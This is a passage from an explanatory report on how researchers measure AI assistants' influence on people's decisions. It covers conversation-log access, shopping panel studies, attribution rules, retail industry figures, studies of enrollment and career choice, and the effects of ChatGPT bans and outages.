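Other influences appear in a log only when the user mentions them. The Inquirer's interviewees said that AI research let them vote with more confidence, an influence that a log would rarely record. A company's logs also don't cover other companies' services. Someone who asks Claude and ChatGPT the same question appears in two sets of logs as two unconnected people, and if they read an AI summary above Google's search results, neither set records it.

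Even within a single service, researchers usually see conversations one at a time. Privacy rules restricted *Who's in Charge?* to single transcripts, so a user who followed Claude's advice on Monday and described the result in a new chat on Friday would not count as having acted on it. Velez and colleagues could connect conversations to later opinions because their participants had agreed to both logging and surveys.

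### Who can study the logs

The company that owns the logs decides who may study them and how. *Who's in Charge?* had four authors, two of whom worked at Anthropic, and it used versions of Claude to judge Claude's conversations.

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups use Anthropic Insights: a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It chose groups it already knew. Each wrote its own questions, tried them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then received results from about 250,000 conversations with Claude. The sample for METR came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. None of the groups saw the Claude conversations themselves. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and anything that could aid misuse, but it had no say over their conclusions, and they were free to publish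 unflattering findings.

Anthropic's staff read every cluster before passing it on, and removed or edited clusters covering between 3% and 4.3% of each group's conversations. The company says it did this mainly because some text described how users had got around its safeguards, and because one of Oxford's questions produced misleading results, apparently due to its wording. Anthropic withheld all the answers to that question. These reasons are sensible, but only Anthropic knows what the missing clusters contained.

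Privacy protection also limits what outsiders could learn about decisions. Anthropic draws a fresh random sample for each study, which makes it harder to identify anyone by combining studies but also rules out following the same users over time. It hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the published data for two weeks. They could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially. Larger minimums would hide more of the rare conversations in which people ask for help with a decision. Under the existing minimums, Free Systems already had to leave out three of the eleven states that held primaries in May because they had too few political conversations.

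## Following people from an AI answer to a purchase

To see what shoppers do after a chat, researchers need volunteers who agree to share both their conversations and their browsing.

Suppose the swimmer from the watch shop asks ChatGPT, instead of the shop's own assistant, for a watch she can wear in the pool. The answer names model X and links to the shop that sells it. She doesn't click the link. A few minutes later she searches Google for "model X watch", clicks a result and buys the watch from the shop. OpenAI has a record of the conversation but not of the sale. Google has a record of the search but not of where she learned the product's name. The shop has a record of the sale and of her visit from Google.

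When someone follows a link, the browser usually passes on the address of the page they came from, and the link itself can carry a tag. The shop's software uses this information to sort visits by source, so it records the swimmer's visit as coming from search. An attribution rule divides credit for an outcome among the contacts that came before it. Many shops use last-click attribution, which gives all the credit to the final contact, so Google search gets credit for the whole sale and ChatGPT gets none. If the result she clicked was an advertisement, the shop also pays Google for the click, and the sale looks like a reason to buy more search ads.

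### From the answer to the product page

Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, measured how often people make this kind of journey. Both work at Scrunch AI, which analyzes for its clients how people move from AI assistants to brands. Their data come from a panel of volunteers in two English-speaking countries. A panel provider records the volunteers' web visits and their conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. The main data cover July to October 2026. Iannelli and Ai do not disclose the panel's size, for commercial reasons, but they publish confidence intervals.

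For each person and each of twenty large online retailers, Iannelli and Ai took the first answer that named the store. A language model sorted the answers into those that named a specific product there, those that suggested the store for what the person needed, and those that only mentioned it. They limited the main group to people who had not visited the store in the past week and whose assistant had brought it up first. They then compared each person's behavior in the 24 hours after the answer with that person's behavior 14, 21 and 28 days earlier.

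| What people did within 24 hours, per 100 answers naming a specific product | Earlier weeks | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for the product's name | 0.4 | 9.3 |
| Opened any product page at the store | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Opened a page for the named product | 0.02 | 2.07 |
| Opened a page for a product the answer did not name | 1.4 | 2.6 to 3.5 |

About 2 answers in 100 led people to view the named product within a day. The paper's best-known figure, 44%, covers only the days when people opened some product page at the store. On 44% of those days, they viewed a product from their own answer (2.07% is 44% of 4.7%).

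People might have viewed those products because they were popular. To check, Iannelli and Ai replaced each person's answer with a stranger's answer that named the same store in the same month, for the same country, product category and kind of request. Only 1.5% of the days then included a matching product. In data from February to June, the share was 42% with people's own answers and 1.2% with strangers' answers. The researchers had fixed their plan for the main analyses before they extracted those data.

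A language model also judged whether a page showed the product in the answer. A person checked 160 cases without knowing the model's judgments or whether the visits came after an answer. The checker confirmed 93% of the model's matches after an answer but only 54% of those from earlier weeks, when true matches were rare. Correcting for these errors lowers the rise from 2.0 to 1.9 visits per 100 answers.

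The swimmer's route through Google was common. After answers that recommended a product or a store, 89% of visits to the store had no trace of the assistant's link, and 54% followed a web search, about the same share as usual. Searches made shortly before the first visit included the name of the product from the answer 28% of the time, compared with 1% in earlier weeks. In the main group, half of the first visits after a specific recommendation came within 19 minutes.

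The 89% overstates how much a shop misses, though, because it includes routine visits by regular customers who would have come anyway. When Iannelli and Ai counted only the visits above each person's usual number, 81% showed no sign of the link. Among people who had not visited in the past week and had received a specific product name, 42.5% of the extra visits came through the link. A shop that counts arrivals through AI links would therefore see over two-fifths of the extra visits from these people, but a much smaller share of those from its regulars.

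Visitors also viewed two or more products in 31.4% of visits after an answer, compared with 26.2% of their other visits, so some may have bought a different watch from the one ChatGPT named. The study can't show what people bought, because its panel records page views but not purchases.

### Customers who were already on their way

A few months earlier, Iannelli and Ai (2026) had asked a similar question about brands in *From Prompt to Purchase*. They linked people's browsing to their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For the seven days after an answer mentioned a well-known brand, they recorded whether the person searched Google for the brand, visited its website, or opened a retailer's page with the brand in its address. The comparison was again with the same person's earlier weeks.

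Across all mentions, searches rose by 2.1 percentage points, visits to the brand's site by 2.4 and visits to retailers' pages by 0.5. But visits to the brand's site were already 1.7 points above their usual level in the three days before the mention, and the answer could not have caused that earlier rise. Visits to similar brands that the answer did not name were flat over the same days.

This is probably because many mentions concern products people already use. Someone who asks how to find a Netflix download or which case fits a Samsung phone is already a customer. After the researchers subtracted the earlier rise and the change for unnamed brands, about 0.5 of the 2.4 points remained.

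They then narrowed the sample to "non-customers", people who had not searched for the brand, visited its site or viewed it at a retailer in the past week. A non-customer in this sense may still own the product. They also separated recommendations from passing mentions, and found that fewer than one mention in ten was a recommendation.

| Within seven days, among non-customers | After a recommendation | After a passing mention |
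|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand | 2.9% → 7.2% (+4.3 points) | 2.5% → 4.3% (+1.8 points) |
| Visited the brand's site | 3.1% → 5.5% (+2.4 points) | 2.7% → 3.8% (+1.1 points) |
| Viewed the brand at a retailer | 0.8% → 1.8% (+1.0 point) | 0.4% → 0.7% (+0.3 points) |

The left-hand figure in each pair is the rate in the earlier weeks. A recommendation had two to three times the effect of a passing mention. This is consistent with influence, because a general burst of online activity should follow both kinds of mention. But the difference could also arise because people who ask for recommendations are closer to buying than people who happen to see a brand name.

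The rise before the mention necessarily disappeared in this narrower sample, because non-customers are defined as people who did not visit the brand's site in the week before. Iannelli and Ai acknowledge this, but they also list the disappearance among the evidence that their controls worked.

One of the paper's extra checks has a related flaw. The reported effect grows to 5.4, 4.5 and 1.0 points when non-customers must have had no contact with the brand for 28 days. The comparison weeks all fall inside those 28 days, so the rate in those weeks is zero by definition. Every later search or visit then counts as an effect of the AI answer, even though some of those people would have come back to the brand anyway. The check therefore doesn't strengthen the result, and the estimates based on one week are better.

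### Influence or existing intent?

People tend to be busy online when they chat with an assistant, so their visits to a site may rise afterwards whatever the assistant said. Visits to news, social media and video sites also rose by about 8 points after conversations, probably not because of the assistant's advice. Both studies deal with this problem fairly well. *Straight to the Product* looks at moments when the same person was equally active at a similar time of day but had received no answer naming any of the stores. Visits to the named product did not rise around those moments.

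The study of brands compared the brands recommended in an AI answer with similar brands that the same answer left out. Searches rose by 4.4 points for a recommended brand and 0.6 for the omitted ones. Visits to the brands' own sites rose by 2.7 and 0.3 points. If the person had simply wanted a running watch that week, for example, interest in all the watch brands should have risen. The difference was less clear for retailers' pages, at 0.8 and 0.3 points with overlapping confidence intervals.

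However, an assistant doesn't choose brands at random. If a runner asks for a light watch with 30 hours of satellite tracking, few models qualify, and a Google search for the same features would probably have turned up some of them. The runner could then have found the same watch without the assistant, and the brands that the answer left out would still have shown no rise.

The comparison with a stranger's answer has the same weakness. The stranger also asked about watches, but may have wanted one for a child or for formal dinners. The 1.5% is therefore a good estimate of how often two people with different needs view the same product, but a poor estimate of how often the runner would have found the same watch by searching. Neither study includes people who researched the same purchase without an assistant, a comparison Luettgau and colleagues made for political questions.

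A person may also have had the brand in mind before asking the AI. Suppose a runner admires a friend's Garmin on Sunday and asks ChatGPT about running watches on Monday. ChatGPT names Garmin, as it probably does for many runners, and she looks it up. Iannelli and Ai write that they can't rule out that a surge of interest in one brand caused both the recommendation and the visit.

The studies offer evidence that such cases are a minority. Searches still rose by 3.4 points when the assistant raised the brand unprompted. In the later study, shoppers had named only 8% of the matching products themselves earlier in the conversation, and removing those barely changed the result. In the previous week, they had viewed 14% of the products named in the conversation, compared with 19% of the products they visited on ordinary days. This evidence is weaker than it looks because these checks would miss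 someone like the runner, who saw the watch on her friend's wrist but never typed "Garmin" or visited its website.

The AI answers very likely changed which page people opened, since few of those who typed a product's exact name within minutes of reading it would probably have done so otherwise. The size of the effect on what they bought is much less certain. Counting people who already intended to buy a product would make the estimates too high. Other errors would make them too low, because the panel misses people who bought in a physical shop, used an app or waited more than a week, as well as shoppers whom an answer put off a product.

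Searches for a recommended brand rose by 6.6 points after ChatGPT's answers and by 1.5 after Gemini's, but there was no clear difference among people who used both. The overall gap is a selection effect, because ChatGPT's users were more inclined to leave the chat and browse, and it is not evidence that ChatGPT is more persuasive.

An accident at OpenAI let Iannelli and Ai test this. In April 2026, after a problem with its training signals, ChatGPT was mentioning fantasy creatures such as goblins in unrelated conversations. After ChatGPT mentioned a creature, its users searched for that creature about 3.2 times as often as Gemini's users did, which supports the idea that the audiences differ. Iannelli and Ai did not report how much a mention raised searches above each person's usual rate. That figure would have been valuable because few people already intended to search for these creatures.

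They propose a randomized test for shopping, in which an assistant names one of several suitable products at random and researchers measure the visits that follow. This would remove the problem of intent, but it would estimate only how far the assistant steers people between products. If the swimmer would have bought model Y from the same shop without ChatGPT's answer, then the answer gained one sale for the maker of model X, lost one for the maker of model Y and changed nothing for the shop except its profit margin. The incremental effect, meaning the sales that would not have occurred without the influence, therefore depends on whose sales the researcher counts.

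### Dividing the credit between an assistant and an ad

Last-click attribution fails the swimmer's case completely, so marketers have developed rules that spread the credit. The rules can disagree even when everyone accepts the same facts. Suppose an experiment has established how many shoppers in 100 buy a watch under four conditions:

- 2 buy with no contact.
- 4 buy after an AI answer only.
- 5 buy after an ad only.
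- 10 buy after both.

Together the two contacts add 8 buyers per 100 shoppers. The answer alone adds 2 and the ad alone adds 3, so the other 3 buyers needed both. Here is how five rules would divide the credit if the ad came last:

| Rule | Credit to the AI answer | Credit to the ad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last click | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Equal split among contacts | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Each contact on its own | 2 | 3 | 5 |
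| Removing each contact in turn | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Shapley value | 3.5 | 4.5 | 8 |

The last-click rule and the equal split credit the contacts with all 10 buyers, including the 2 who would have bought without any contact. Measuring each contact on its own leaves out the 3 buyers who needed both. Removing each contact in turn counts those 3 twice. Buyers fall from 10 to 5 without the answer and from 10 to 4 without the ad, so the losses add up to 11, although the contacts produced only 8 buyers. The same double counting happens with any causes that work together, such as the bulb and the wire in Rothman's lamp.

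The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains of a group, averages the buyers each contact adds over every order in which the contacts could arrive. If the AI answer comes first, it raises the number of buyers from 2 to 4, a gain of 2. If it comes second, it raises the number from 5 to 10, a gain of 5, so its average is 3.5. The ad adds 3 buyers when it comes first and 6 when it comes second, for an average of 4.5. The two averages add up to the total gain of 8 because the method gives each contact half of the 3 buyers who needed both.

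That makes the Shapley value convenient for budgeting, but no decision about the assistant would change sales by 3.5. The shop would lose 5 buyers if the AI answer disappeared while the ad was running, and gain 2 if the answer appeared without the ad. A manager predicting the effect of a change needs one of those two figures, depending on whether the ad is running.

The swimmer's case is more complicated because the AI answer can lead to the other contact. She searched for model X after reading its name in the answer, and an ad appeared above her search results. If nobody would have seen the ad without the answer, removing the answer would reduce the number of buyers from 10 to 2, a loss of 8. Removing the ad would still lose only 6. Shapley's average would then include a case that never occurs, in which shoppers see the ad but no answer.

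This also assumes that the four buying rates come from an experiment. If the shop only observes which contacts each shopper had, the rate of 10 in 100 may reflect keen shoppers who both ask an assistant and click on ads, and the Shapley value would not correct for this. Iannelli and Ai cite large field experiments on advertising in which the credit companies calculated from such observations differed about tenfold from the true effect. Ads in search results often reached people who would have bought anyway.

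### What Salesforce and Adobe count

Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, publishes annual figures on Cyber Week, the shopping week around Thanksgiving. In *AI and Agents Propel Cyber Week to Record $336.6B in Global Spend* (2025), it announced that AI and AI agents had "influenced" 20% of all orders worldwide and "driven" $67 billion in sales. An agent is an AI program that can carry out tasks for a shopper or a shop, such as starting a return. The $67 billion is about 20% of $336.6 billion, so "influenced" and "driven" seem to describe the same sales.

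The company says this influence comes through personalized product recommendations and conversational customer service, but it doesn't define how much of either an order must involve to count. The count might include a shopper who scrolls past a row of recommended watches and buys the one she came for. In the invented watch shop, the closest measure is the share of buyers who had used the assistant, which was 48%, while the net shift was 14%.

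To produce its figures, Salesforce observes shopping by more than 1.5 billion people through its commerce, marketing and customer-service software, then extrapolates to the whole retail industry. *Canadian Online Sales Surge 8.9% on Cyber Monday* (Rivett, 2026) describes the same basis for Salesforce's 2026 data. Software inside a shop can record the shop's own recommendations, but not a conversation with ChatGPT. The swimmer's purchase, in which an AI answer may have been decisive, could easily be missing from the 20%.

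Salesforce's *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend* again implies a share of 20%, out of $1.29 trillion for the whole season. In November 2026 the company forecast $75.8 billion in AI-influenced sales for that year's Cyber Week, or 21% of the online total, according to TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026).

After Cyber Week, The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reported that one in five shoppers had started their shopping that week with AI. This doesn't confirm the forecast, because it counts people who started with AI, while the forecast counts sales that AI touched at any point. A third "one in five" comes from a Salesforce survey of 501 Australians, reported in Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week*, in which 20% said AI was now their first stop when they shop. None of the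 three figures is the share of sales that would have been lost without AI.

The software company Adobe uses a narrower measure, traffic from AI sources to US retail sites. According to its *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), this traffic was 91% higher on Cyber Monday than a year earlier and 1,373% higher than two years earlier. Growth therefore slowed sharply, from about 670% the year before to 91%. These percentages don't show how much traffic there is, so it could still be small.

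Adobe measures AI traffic by clicks on a link, so the swimmer would not appear in its AI figures. Adobe would count her as a visitor from search, and if she had clicked on an ad, her purchase would be part of the 31.5% of Cyber Monday revenue that Adobe credits to paid search. In the panel data on twenty retailers, a report based on links would have missed about eight of every nine visits that followed a recommendation.

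Visits from AI sources also led to purchases 72% more often than other visits, up from 17% more often in 2025, and brought in 103% more revenue per visit. If 3 in 100 ordinary visits end in a purchase, about 5 in 100 AI visits do. This doesn't show that AI caused the two extra purchases, because people who click on a product in an AI answer have often already described what they want and compared a few options, whereas ordinary traffic includes people who tapped on a social media post out of boredom. Ordinary visits also include shoppers like the swimmer, so AI has influenced people in both groups. The jump from 17% to 72% could mean that AI answers had become more useful, or that different people were clicking on them.

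Growth figures may impress retailers more. The Agile Brand Guide reports that in Cyber Week 2026, sales grew 69% faster at brands with AI shopping agents than at traditional retailers. Salesforce put the difference at 32% for Cyber Week 2025, and claimed alongside its 2026 forecast that growth was seven times as fast. These ratios vary widely because the growth rates being compared are small.

Salesforce reported that sales in the 2025 holiday season grew 59% faster at brands with shopping agents than at brands without them. Retail TouchPoints' *Record-Breaking Results* gives the underlying rates, which were 6.2% and 3.9%. If two such brands had each had sales of $1,000 the year before, they would now have sales of $1,062 and $1,039. Even if the agents caused the entire difference, they would account for $23, or about 2% of the first brand's sales. The true figure may well be lower, since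 only about a fifth of retailers had launched an agent before the season, and those early adopters may already have been growing faster than the rest.

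## Comparing places, groups and dates, with career choice as the main case

A student may take two years to choose a degree and will probably choose only once, whereas a shopper can buy a watch minutes after reading an AI answer. Slow, rare decisions like the student's are hard to study with experiments, because researchers would have to recruit thousands of students, wait years for the outcome and keep the control group from hearing about AI in the meantime.

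AI can affect a career choice through advice, as when a student asks ChatGPT which degree would suit her, or through expectations, as when she drops accounting because she thinks software will soon do the work. Expectations should push many students in the same direction, so they can change enrollment totals. Advice may send one student to nursing and another to computing, which would hardly change the totals. Enrollment studies therefore provide little evidence about advice, and none of those described below measures it.

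Researchers can vary some of what students expect by randomizing the information they receive. According to its registration, *Adapting to AI* (Chuan et al., 2026) will tell some undergraduates at a large state university how generative AI has changed various occupations and give others placebo information. The researchers plan to link the students' answers to university records of courses, majors and graduation. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice* (Cullen et al., 2026) is registered as an experiment in which people read either an optimistic or a pessimistic account of AI and jobs, or learn the AI exposure of two fields they are considering. *Generative AI and Career Choices* (Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zollner) used hypothetical choices to study how more than 7,000 Swiss adolescents value working with AI in a future job.

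These designs can show how one more piece of information affects people who have already heard a great deal about AI. To estimate the effect of everything students have heard since 2022, researchers have to compare subjects, places and dates.

### A fall from 100 applications to 88

Suppose applications to a subject that AI is good at fall from 100 to 88 after the launch of a chatbot, while applications to other subjects fall from 100 to 97. A difference-in-differences analysis subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group, which gives an estimated fall of 9 (12 minus 3).

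The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the chatbot the exposed subject would also have lost 3. Nobody can observe that, and the same four numbers fit several other stories:

| What would have happened without AI | Exposed subject | Other subjects | True effect on the exposed subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups would have shrunk equally | 97 | 97 | −9 |
| The exposed subject was already shrinking faster | 93 | 97 | −5 |
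| Both would have shrunk more, but AI sent 2 applicants to the other subjects | 95 | 95 | −7 |
| Neither would have shrunk, because AI put people off every subject | 100 | 100 | −12 |

Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. If they did for a decade before the launch, the second row becomes less likely. This check can't rule out the bottom two rows, in which either AI also changed the comparison group or another event affected only the exposed subject around the time of the launch.

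The estimate is also a net shift, so it would be the same if AI drove 20 students away from the subject and attracted 11 others.

### Enrollment at 1,019 colleges

The most detailed study of enrollment is *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?* (Light, 2026). Light collected course catalogs and class sizes from 1,019 US colleges and universities. He used software to extract the tasks in each course description, such as "analyze data" or "write essays", then scored each of 52 fields by how much of that work language models can do. Statistics and computer science scored highest, followed by English and the social sciences.

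Light then compared fields within the same college, year by year, starting from 2022–23. By 2025–26, enrollment had fallen by about 1.5% more for each additional SD of exposure, or 15 fewer enrollments in a field that would have had 1,000. One SD is roughly the gap in exposure between sociology and computer science. The effect is statistically significant and has been growing, but it has barely changed how students are distributed across fields.

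Before ChatGPT, the same comparison gave differences close to zero. This supports parallel trends less than it appears to, because computer science was booming while English was shrinking. Both fields are highly exposed to AI, so their opposite trends could cancel out in the average. If the computing boom then ended for reasons unrelated to AI, the average would still turn negative. Light acknowledges that the long decline of English accounts for part of the result.

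Exposure also affects students in two ways that the data can't separate. A course becomes easier to pass if a chatbot can write the essays, which should attract students, but it looks less valuable if a chatbot can do the graduate's job, which should repel them. The 1.5% is the net effect after these partly offset each other. Light also counts seats in courses, and a student who skips an introductory programming class may never have planned to major in the subject.

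Other analyses of majors seem to disagree. *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs analysis in which enrollment in computer science and in computer programming each fell by more than 10% in 2025–26, while healthcare and engineering rose by about 3% on average. Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organization, found that enrollment in the most AI-exposed degrees was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017, even though computer science had shrunk by 8% in the past year.

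Much of this conflict comes from how the analyses classify engineering. Eckhardt and Goldschlag class it as highly exposed because they score a degree by the jobs its graduates take. Light rates its exposure lower, and Lichtenberg describes it as a less exposed field. A student who picks engineering therefore counts as moving toward AI in the first analysis and as avoiding it in the other two.

The starting year matters too. Enrollment can have risen since 2017 but fallen since 2022, and a rise since 2017 doesn't show what enrollment would have been without AI. Eckhardt and Goldschlag compared individual degrees between 2024 and 2025 and found that the more exposed ones tended to grow less, as in Light's data, but the relationship just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

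In Britain, applications to AI degrees rose by 15% in 2025 while applications to computing degrees as a whole fell by 10%, according to BCS, the professional body for computing. AI may have led some students to change subject in order to study it. That could also explain why total enrollment moved so little even though 16% of US students told Gallup they had already changed fields because of AI. Eckhardt and Goldschlag point out that the survey didn't ask which way they had moved.

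Graduates have shown little sign so far of leaving the fields they trained for. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that the share of young computer science graduates working in computing and mathematical jobs fell by less than one percentage point between the years before the pandemic and 2023–24. That comparison could omit graduates who were still unemployed and holding out for a job in their field.

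### The job market as a competing cause

Students also look at whether last year's graduates found work. In US payroll records, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed jobs was 19% lower in mid-2026 than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed jobs. Economists dispute how much of such gaps AI caused. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), Morgan Frank and colleagues date the start of the deterioration to early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched.

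A student who avoids programming because her cousin can't find a programming job is reacting to the job market. If AI reduced the hiring, then AI contributed to her decision, though she may never have thought about AI. If employers cut back because borrowing had become more expensive, AI did not contribute. Enrollment falls in either case. The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years* reports that Light sees the decline in computer science as a warning sign, not as proof that AI caused it.

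Adjusting for the state of the job market removes the effect of a downturn unrelated to AI, but it also removes any influence AI had on students by reducing hiring. Without the adjustment, the estimate includes both.

### Swiss apprenticeships

Swiss data allow a closer look at timing, because most young people there choose among about 240 apprenticeships at around age 15. Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter (2023), in *This Time It's Different*, analyzed searches for open positions on the national apprenticeship website from January 2021 to June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, while many of that year's applicants were still looking.

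Searches fell by about 8% after the launch. The fall was about 14% for occupations made up mainly of cognitive tasks and 5% for mainly manual ones. Searches for occupations with the highest requirements in the local language fell by 15%. The number of advertised positions did not detectably change, so employers don't seem to have caused the drop.

Subtracting 5 from 14 gives a difference-in-differences estimate of 9 points, but the researchers put that analysis in an appendix. They thought manual occupations had also been affected, perhaps because teenagers were unsure which skills would last, as in the bottom row of the table above. Their main estimate compares searches before and after the launch, adjusting for month, year and occupation.

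The model allows for differences between years. If these are calendar years, the whole of 2023 came after the launch, so the model can't distinguish an effect of ChatGPT in 2023 from anything else that was different about that year. The 8% would then depend almost entirely on how December 2022 differed from December 2021. In the published version, *This time it's different*, Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter (2025) used several other methods and still found a strong decline in the short and medium term.

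They also found that the number of signed apprenticeship contracts did not fall. That can happen when there are more applicants than places. If 120 teenagers compete for 100 places and 10 lose interest, employers can still fill all 100. The influence would then appear in who got the places, and the researchers did find signs of weaker applicants, particularly for commercial office jobs, the most common apprenticeship in the country.

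The declining interest in commercial training also has a competing explanation besides AI. Switzerland reformed the training in 2023, adding digital skills and a requirement to learn two foreign languages, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss youth in vocational training seek jobs less prone to automation*. The language requirement gave teenagers who disliked languages a new reason to look elsewhere within months of ChatGPT's launch. In a separate national survey, commercial apprenticeships became significantly less popular in 2024 for the first time in six years. Martina Mousson, who worked on it, said AI may have played a part but that "claiming this definitively is still speculative".

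### When access to AI disappears

The launch of ChatGPT simultaneously changed what people could ask a chatbot and what they expected of AI. Interruptions to the service come closer to isolating the effect of using the tool, because people who lose access for a day still remember what AI can do.

On March 31, 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT over data privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users there until late April. No single country is a perfect comparison for Italy, so some researchers use a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected places that matches the affected place before the event. Suppose that in the two months before the ban, an index of online activity was 50 and then 54 in Italy, 40 and then 42 in country A, and 60 and then 66 in country B. An equal mix of A and B gives 50 and 54, the same as Italy. If A then reaches 43 and B reaches 69, the mix predicts 56 for Italy without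 the ban. If Italy's actual figure is 53, the estimated effect of the ban is −3.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in Italy and in other European countries, and estimated a sizable but brief drop in output after the ban. It then used a synthetic control to study the use of tools for getting around the block, such as the Tor network, which hides where its users are, and concluded that the drop was brief because Italians had regained access. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that in the working week after the ban, the share of Google searches about VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, was 20.6 percentage points higher in Italy than its synthetic control predicted. Researchers who treat all Italians as cut off will therefore underestimate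 what ChatGPT did for the people who lost access.

*Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. The period after the ban provides a useful check, since any effect of the ban should fade once access returns. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compared Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts covering the same company. During the ban, the Italian analysts' reports showed fewer signs of AI-generated text, and the Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign analysts did. Since both groups covered the same company, news about it can't easily explain the gap.

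A ban can also serve as an instrumental variable, something that changes how many people use AI and affects their decisions in no other way. Researchers divide the change in decisions by the change in use, as they do for a complier average causal effect in a field experiment. If a ban lowered the share of analysts using ChatGPT by 20 percentage points and the number of forecasts by 4%, the loss would be 20% among analysts who stopped using it because of the ban. The result would not apply to analysts who kept using ChatGPT through a VPN.

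### Trading during ChatGPT outages

Outages can also act as instruments, and they have produced one of the clearest measurements of real decisions. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) identifies 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped US stock market hours. For 2,340 stocks, it compares individual investors' trading in each five-minute interval of an outage with trading in the same stock at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. During outages, these investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%.

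The result held when He excluded days with company news or major economic announcements, and a placebo test found no effect. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, had already found a significant drop in total trading volume during outages, especially for companies with fresh news. According to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng teaches, the drop was about 6% across eight outages between February and August 2023. The two studies agree closely, but their periods overlap, so they probably share some outages.

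The 5.6% cut in trading is an average over all individual investors, including those who never use ChatGPT. The data don't include individual accounts, so they don't show how many people the outages affected. If people who were using ChatGPT at the time normally did 40% of the trading, they would have cut their trading by 14%, but if they did only 10%, the cut would be 56%. Investors who switched to another chatbot would make the measured effect too small. Those who waited an hour and then made the same trade would make it too large, because the comparison counts a delayed trade as a missing one.

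During outages, he found no detectable change in how strongly investors leaned toward buying or selling overall, but stocks moved together less. The strongest common pattern in returns across the market explained 11.4% of their variation, compared with 17.0% at other times. He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike. However, thinner trading during outages might also weaken the common pattern, and without the investors' conversations he can't show which answers they had read.

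Outage studies miss any influence AI had before the outage began. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, includes a test on automated trading programs that exploit price differences on blockchains. Their activity stayed within a few percent of its usual rate while AI providers were down. AI may have helped write such a program, but the program doesn't need AI to run. Similarly, a student who chose nursing in March on a chatbot's advice won't change her mind when the chatbot goes offline in May.

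We have therefore learned little about careers from access shocks. None of these studies of bans and outages measures a choice of degree or job, and a student who loses ChatGPT for an afternoon can ask her question the next day. Even a four-week ban would matter only if it fell just before an application deadline, and it would not change her expectations about AI and jobs.

Staggered launches offer a longer gap in access. If a university system gave its campuses free access to an AI adviser in different years, researchers could compare the majors that students chose at early and late campuses, much as the study of Claude conversations compared states with early and late primaries. The launch order would have to be unrelated to what students would have chosen anyway, so starting with the most technical campuses would bias the comparison. Linked records would also help. Humlum and Vestergaard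 (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked large surveys on chatbot use in Denmark to official employment records, which show the same people's working lives. Even with such records, workers who choose to use chatbots may already be more inclined to change jobs.

### Traces in people's wording

AI also leaves traces in text, including text by people who would never mention it in a survey. Chatbots use some words, such as "delve", more often than most human writers do. Suppose a word appeared in 1 of every 1,000 research abstracts for years, and then in 12 of every 1,000 soon after chatbots became popular. The increase of 11 in 1,000 suggests that AI affected the wording of at least 1.1% of abstracts. The true share would be higher, because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain that word. Researchers can raise this minimum estimate by counting abstracts that contain any word from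 a long list of such words. The list should contain words of style, since a word like "vaccine" can become more common because of events in the world.

*The Behavioral Signature of GenAI in Scientific Communication*, a discussion paper by Nikos Askitas from the labor economics institute IZA, looked for a broader change in the institute's own economics abstracts. Their word length, variety of vocabulary and readability shifted abruptly and lastingly toward the style of machine-generated text. The paper's summary gives ChatGPT's release date as March 2023, about three months late. If the analysis used this date, it would count some affected papers as unaffected, which would tend to make the shift look less abrupt.

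The same counting works on recordings of speech. A speaker who says "delve" in an unscripted conversation may have picked up the word from a chatbot, or from colleagues who use one. If she is reading aloud, she may only be repeating a script that AI helped to write.

AI can change the wording of an application essay without changing what the applicant believes. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) compares nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program in public policy from three admissions cycles before ChatGPT and three after it. The essays improved substantially once AI was widely available, particularly those of international applicants. But an applicant who asks a chatbot to polish her reasons for studying public policy has already decided to apply. Her essay contains strong evidence of AI use but almost none about whether AI influenced her choice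 of career.

A word count can also miss AI's influence. A student whom a chatbot talked out of law school may write about it entirely in her own words. In the autocomplete experiments, even people who accepted none of the suggested text moved toward the assistant's opinion. AI writing can also affect a career through someone else's decision. An admissions committee may mark down an applicant whose essay reads as machine-made, and she might never learn why she was rejected.

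## From effects on individuals to effects on a population

Studies of enrollment start from a total and look for AI's share in it. Researchers can also work the other way, from the average effect on one person up to a whole electorate or market:

shift in the total = share of people exposed × average effect on them × share of the effect that lasts until the decision

### An invented election

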